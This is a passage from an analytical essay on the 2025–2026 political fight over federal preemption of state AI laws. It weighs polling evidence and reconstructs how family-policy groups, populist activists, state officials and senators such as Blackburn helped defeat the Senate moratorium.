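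The other poll came from Common Sense Media and Echelon Insights, a firm with Republican founders. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (Common Sense Media, 2025) reports that 59 per cent of 1,022 voters opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50 per cent to 31. IFS found a gap of more than 20 points among Trump voters, so two pollsters asking different questions got similar results among the voters Republican senators cared about most.

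### Sponsors, wording and public knowledge

Both sponsors were campaigning against the moratorium and published their polls to influence the Senate, so their questions need close examination. The IFS question was short and fairly neutral. It did not mention children, deepfakes or technology companies, any of which would have increased opposition. But it also gave no argument for the moratorium, such as competition with China or the cost of fifty sets of rules, and it used "block", a harsher word than "pause". It also described the House's flat ban, though by 18 June the Senate was considering a condition on broadband money instead.

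Wording made a large difference in Common Sense Media's poll. 81 per cent agreed that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", 22 points more than opposed the provision when asked about it directly. Among Republicans the difference was 28 points. The lower figures from the direct question are more trustworthy, since few people will say that they want to force anyone to sit on the sidelines.

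Most respondents probably knew little about the moratorium. Toscano and Bailey, who wrote up the June poll for IFS, acknowledged that Americans were unaware of the provision when the House passed it. Many respondents were therefore reacting to a single sentence they had just read, and more than a quarter would not take a side. The poll is good evidence that the idea made a bad first impression, but weaker evidence that voters would have punished a senator for supporting it.

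The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* of November 2025 found almost the same balance after five more months of public debate: 57 per cent opposed, 19 per cent in favour and 24 per cent unsure. This time YouGov asked about adding the measure to "a military spending bill", so some respondents may have objected more to the choice of bill than to preemption. Among Trump voters, 43 per cent were opposed, 25 per cent in favour and 32 per cent unsure. Their opposition fell short of the "majorities across parties" that IFS claimed in its summary.

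The Institute for Family Studies' press release described that poll as the third to confirm public opposition to preemption. The second, from September, did not really measure opposition to preemption. Voters were asked whether Congress should give priority to making chatbots safer for children or to helping the AI industry, with preemption as an example of such help. They chose children by 9 to 1, but someone who wanted both a child-safety law and a single national standard would have given the same answer. A poll for the Alliance for a Better Future had a similar flaw. Mitchell reported that 77 per cent of voters preferred a candidate who protects minors to one who wants no AI restrictions, a position few politicians hold.

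Opponents of preemption also cited polls about AI regulation rather than preemption itself. In November 2025 Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, pointed to a Gallup survey in which 79 per cent of Republicans wanted government rules on AI safety and data security. Respondents who wanted such rules could still prefer that Congress write them.

Polls are mixed on which level of government voters prefer to regulate AI. Public Citizen, summarising the Common Sense Media poll, reported that 53 per cent of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI appropriately. But in a Fox News poll a year later, 51 per cent of registered voters thought the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for AI, against 39 per cent for state governments (Balara 2026). The two results are compatible if most people want both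 levels involved, as 73 per cent told Common Sense Media they did. On that reading, voters disliked the moratorium because it removed one regulator, and a federal law with real protections might have been much more popular.

### The candidate experiment

In January 2026 IFS tested whether a politician's position on preemption would affect votes. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people, with a national sample and larger local samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. They asked each respondent to imagine learning that a candidate for Congress in their district supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. They chose the policy and the candidate's party (Democratic or Republican) at random. Respondents then said whether this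 information made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

The score for each position is the percentage of respondents who became more likely to support the candidate minus the percentage who became less likely. Respondents saw positions chosen at random, so differences between the scores should reflect the positions rather than who answered. Each respondent also saw only one combination, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another. This design is better than asking people whether an issue matters to them, because most will say yes.

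Liability for harm to children was popular with supporters of both parties, but Republicans' views on preemption varied by state. Toscano and Stone found that Republicans nationally had "fairly neutral views" of candidates who supported preemption, while Republicans in the six states were more hostile. In the 17 states where Trump's share of the 2024 vote was highest, voters of both parties penalised Republican candidates who backed preemption, while in the states where his share was lowest, Republican voters preferred such candidates.

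This complicates IFS's case that Republican voters reject preemption everywhere, but the pattern makes sense. Utah Republicans who want to stop preemption are defending laws that Republicans wrote, while California Republicans may see preemption as relief from a Democratic legislature, much as Vance did. Michigan does not fit this explanation well. Its Republicans were among the most hostile, even though Trump won the state only narrowly and Toscano and Stone place it among the "purple" states, where they found no penalty overall.

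Small subgroups may be part of the reason. Dividing 6,200 people among six combinations leaves about 1,000 for each, and dividing those by party and then by three groups of states could leave fewer than 200 in some comparisons. With 170 people, the margin of error is about 7.5 points for a single percentage and larger for a score that subtracts one percentage from another. The broad contrast between strongly Republican and strongly Democratic states is more believable than the exact result for any one state.

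Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about switching their votes "with a grain of salt". Random assignment shows how a candidate's position changes what respondents say they would do, but a real campaign also involves inflation, immigration and the candidates themselves. They are less careful when they write that no pro-AI position wins votes for politicians, because in their own results, Republicans in Democratic states favoured candidates who support preemption. For a Republican senator from Tennessee or Missouri, however, the finding that mattered was the one from strongly Republican states, where the experiment supports IFS.

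## What part the groups played in the Senate defeat

Senator Marsha Blackburn had been fighting the moratorium for a month when IFS published its poll on 25 June 2025. A week before the poll, she and Maria Cantwell denounced the moratorium at a press briefing with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington State, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). So the family groups did not recruit Blackburn, the senator who mattered most, but they may have helped keep her opposed, or win her back after she made a deal with Ted Cruz.

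### The last week

On 25 June Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky wrote to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, asking him to take the moratorium out of the bill. But Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025) reported that Blackburn had also privately offered Cruz a two-year pause that would have exempted existing state AI laws, civil lawsuits and rules on children's online safety. Her spokesperson said that she still opposed Cruz's provision, but she was evidently prepared to accept some kind of moratorium.

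Two days later, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas told congressional leaders that they could not support "a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Blackburn's office announced the same day that she would offer an amendment to strike the moratorium because her talks with Cruz had failed (Axios, *Blackburn to offer amendment to strip AI pause from budget bill*, 2025).

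On 29 June she dropped that plan and accepted the five-year version. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025), she said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico, reports that Blackburn also accepted the deal because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, which would require technology companies to shield children from material such as online bullying and posts about eating disorders.

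The deal lasted about a day. Around eight in the evening on 30 June, during the Senate's marathon session of votes on amendments, Blackburn announced she was withdrawing from it. An hour later she filed an amendment to strike the whole section, with Cantwell as a co-sponsor. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then joined as a co-sponsor. Early on 1 July Cruz gave up and backed the amendment too, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at about four in the morning. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against it.

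### Why Blackburn withdrew

Blackburn's stated reasons included protecting children. In a statement reproduced in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She was therefore willing to override state laws once federal protections were in place.

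On the Senate floor, however, Blackburn said that she and Cruz had failed to find a compromise that would "protect our governors, our state legislators, our attorney generals" and worried House members, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* (Brodkin, 2025). A week later, her article *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025) cited 37 attorneys general and 17 governors and named no advocacy group. The groups may still have influenced her, because a senator looks better answering to governors than to lobbyists. She had also publicly praised the coalition letter that IFS and NCOSE signed, though it had not kept her from making the deal with Cruz.

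Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, the most detailed account of 30 June, credits the populists. It reports that Mike Davis phoned Steve Bannon at eight that morning, called the compromise worse than the original, and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon says he then spoke to Blackburn and promised her his audience's support. At about six that evening he announced on air that she had abandoned the deal, two hours before she confirmed it. The two were therefore probably in contact, but the timing doesn't show that he changed her mind, and Blackburn's spokesperson denied that he did.

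Davis also told Nguyen that 3,000 listeners had contacted their senators 9,000 times, though he is the only source for the figure. Spread evenly over the 53 Republican offices, that would be about 170 contacts each, enough for an office to notice. Nguyen's other sources, Republican staffers and technology lobbyists, agreed that Bannon and Davis were responsible. So did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI.

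Transformer gives more weight to the legal analysis that LawAI published on the night of the deal. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders the next day, and Blackburn learned that the deal's text might not protect the laws she wanted to save. Transformer gives much of the credit for the defeat to LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, but it also reports the calls from Bannon and Davis.

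These accounts are compatible. LawAI supplied a reason to withdraw, and Bannon could assure a Republican senator that Trump's supporters would back her if she did. The two men also made a version of the legal argument. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* quotes them on a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would defeat protections for children and artists.

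None of these accounts reports that a family-policy group lobbied Blackburn that day. Nor does AP's reconstruction, which mentions Heritage and unnamed "social groups" and children's safety groups. The committee's release quotes about two dozen critics of the deal, but the only conservatives it quotes by name are Bannon and Davis. Cantwell's staff chose the quotations, so the absence of family-policy groups proves little, but IFS doesn't claim a larger part either. In *Putting Family First in Technology*, an interview on the institute's own website, Toscano told Bullivant that IFS "did what we usually do: public education", by which he meant signing letters, writing editorials and commissioning the poll. He gave the main credit to Blackburn and Hawley, and called the bill analyses by three Heritage staff members crucial. An advocacy group has reason to exaggerate its role to its own supporters,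 so his modesty is believable. But he also mentioned other friends who might not want to be named, and private lobbying often leaves no record.

IFS released its poll on the day the three senators wrote to Thune, but no report connects the two, and Hawley had promised on Bannon's programme the day before to get the moratorium removed. The evidence that other campaigners used the poll is stronger. ARI's *GOP State Leaders Urge Congress Not to Pass AI Law Moratorium* cited it that week when announcing a panel of Republican state legislators, one of them from Tennessee.

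### The vote count

The amendment to strike the moratorium needed a simple majority. If all 47 Democrats and allied independents voted for it, three Republican votes would produce a 50–50 tie, and the amendment would fail unless Vice President JD Vance voted for it. He was unlikely to do so because the administration supported the moratorium. Opponents therefore needed four Republicans.

By 27 June the moratorium's opponents seemed to have the four Republican votes they needed. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as its most ardent Republican opponents, and reported that John Cornyn was worried about the effect on a new Texas AI law. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reported that two more Republicans, Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida, had expressed concerns. When Blackburn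 accepted a deal on the moratorium, only three declared Republican opponents remained, one too few to defeat it.

Whether Blackburn's return decided the matter depends on how firmly the other Republicans opposed the moratorium. On 30 June, *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill’s ‘vote-a-rama’* (Gross, 2025) listed Hawley, Johnson and Jerry Moran of Kansas as expected to vote against it. Paul had told the Tribune that he would support an amendment, which made four Republicans without Blackburn. By Nguyen's more cautious count, only Hawley and Paul were certain, so Blackburn brought the Senate to a tie and Collins broke it.

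Nguyen's count is probably closer to what senators believed at the time, because Republican lobbyists thought on Monday morning that they had the votes. Senators expected to rebel may also reconsider when the president wants the bill passed. According to Andrews, Cruz said on the floor that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Supporters hoped Trump would endorse it publicly during the night, but he never did. Davis says he had urged the president to stay neutral.

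The 99 to 1 vote greatly overstates opposition to preemption. Before Cruz gave up, six Republicans had come out against the moratorium or were expected to vote against it: Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Johnson, Moran and Collins. Another 46 voted with them at the end, including Cruz, who had written the provision. By then a vote to keep the moratorium couldn't save it, and an opponent could have used that vote in a campaign ad about child safety. Cruz admitted that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". The vote is good evidence that Republicans didn't want to defend the moratorium in public once it was lost, but most of them had been ready to let it pass.

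### The other pressures

State officials opposed the moratorium earlier than most of the family groups, and with more authority. Attorneys general wrote to Congress in May. Blackburn counted 37 of them and Cantwell's office counted 40, perhaps because the higher figure includes signatories from outside the 50 states. In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states did the same. Many of these officials were Republicans defending laws that they had passed or had to enforce. Their objections best explain why senators such as Cornyn, who had no record of campaigning against the technology companies, were uneasy about the moratorium.

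The officials often made child-protection arguments themselves. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote to Cruz and Cornyn asking them to remove the moratorium. She told the Tribune that Texas would be unable to enforce protections against "deepfake AI child pornography". She recalled to Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, thinking that Texas had only just passed its law and that the legislature would not meet again for two years.

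The family groups may have had their greatest influence through their earlier work on state laws, though that influence is hard to measure. Toscano told Bullivant that the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) had contributed to several dozen state laws on pornography sites, app stores, devices and social media. Years of such work had got Republican legislators used to regulating technology on behalf of children and had given them laws to defend. But most of those laws were not about AI, and many legislators would have defended their state's powers without prompting from IFS.

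Blackburn had other reasons to listen to people in Tennessee. The state's music industry wanted to keep the ELVIS Act, and her private offer to Cruz would have exempted it. In her article of 7 July, she listed copyright and the copying of voices before sexual images of children among the harms. In August she announced her run for governor of Tennessee. It is reasonable to infer from the timing that, as a prospective candidate, she would not have wanted to overrule her state's attorney general and its best-known industry.

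Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the bill in May without knowing that it contained the moratorium. On 3 June she said she would vote no if the bill came back from the Senate with the moratorium intact. The House eventually passed the Senate's bill by 218 votes to 214. If Greene had switched, it would still have passed, by 217 to 215, but one more defection would have defeated it in a tie. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservatives, also opposed the moratorium, so leaders had reason to fear that others would join Greene. Blackburn's remark about House members suggests that the threat had some influence in the Senate.

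Cruz's decision to tie the moratorium to broadband grants also backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), because it let opponents warn every state that its share of the $42 billion was at risk. That argument reached senators who had no strong views on chatbots.

Parents made the child-protection case more forcefully than any institute could. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quoted a letter in which Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Garcia was among the bereaved parents who appealed to lawmakers in the final week.

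Democrats supplied 47 of the 51 votes needed. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) described the Republican dissent as a "small rebellion" that was enough only because Democrats were united. Conservative family groups had little to do with that unity. According to Obsolete, other advocates were still working hard to secure it in the last week.

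With so many other opponents, the moratorium would probably have failed even if IFS, NCOSE and the family policy councils had stayed silent. Its failure would have been much less likely without child protection as an issue. Transformer points out that Blackburn accepted a moratorium when she believed it spared laws protecting children and artists, and rejected it when she learned that it might not. In its view, a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks from AI would probably have passed. That can't be proved, but Blackburn's conduct fits it better than it fits a general attachment to states' rights. The family groups helped make child protection matter to Republicans, but so did parents, attorneys general and much larger child-safety organisations such as Common Sense Media.

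### Preemption after the vote

Republican leaders tried again within five months, seeking to add preemption to the NDAA in November 2025, which is further evidence that the 99 votes had not settled the matter. UnHerd (2025) described opposition ranging from Bannon, Hawley and Paul to Governors Gavin Newsom of California and Ron DeSantis of Florida. IFS commissioned a new poll and campaigned against the plan. Congress left preemption out of the bill in December without either chamber voting on any wording, including any exemption for child protection.

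The groups were on the winning side again, but this result is weaker evidence of their influence than the July vote. The defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans would have needed at least seven Democratic votes. Democrats could therefore have blocked preemption even if all conservatives had supported it.

Despite the letter from IFS and its allies, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December that penalised states for regulating AI, which he could do without 60 votes in the Senate. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose part of their remaining BEAD money, a narrower version of Cruz's idea.

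The order's exemption for child safety appears only in its instructions for drafting a federal law. Trump told his advisers to propose legislation that would override state AI laws but keep lawful state protections for children. The exemption does not bind the task force or protect a state's broadband money, so the federal government could still sue over a companion-chatbot law even if the proposed legislation would exempt it. The groups failed to stop the order, though its wording shows that the White House now saw a political risk in appearing to override child-safety laws.

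Some of the moratorium's fiercest opponents later supported a different form of preemption. In December Blackburn proposed a single federal framework for AI, with protections for children and artists, which became the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Davis praising the framework because it would "end the 50-state patchwork", almost the same words Cruz and his allies had used for the moratorium.

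The White House published its own framework in March 2026, asking Congress for one national standard and including child protection among its aims. Axios called the framework "light-touch" and expected it to disappoint advocates of strong online-safety rules. Within days, the Alliance for a Better Future began its campaign for tougher rules. The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) also backed Blackburn's bill as a better version of the national standard. *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook*, an article IFS republished, contrasted the bill's "strict child safeguards" with proposals that would override state laws and offer only minimal safeguards. The institute's *Four Cheers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* endorsed the bill outright.

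Since 2025, IFS had wanted a federal standard to protect children, but this strategy risks leaving them unprotected from harms that Congress has not thought of, unless states may add to the standard. A state exemption lets legislatures respond to products that do not exist yet.

In June 2026 a House draft proposed to limit state AI laws for three years instead of ten. The shorter term makes the proposal easier to defend, but three years is still a long time in the life of a consumer product. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, and Sewell Setzer died 17 months later, in February 2024. For the family groups, the length of the limits therefore matters less than what states may still do while they are in force.

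As of early December 2026, Congress has not broadly preempted state AI laws. States can still pass and enforce their own AI laws, including ones on chatbots and deepfakes, unless a court strikes them down or a narrower federal statute overrides them.
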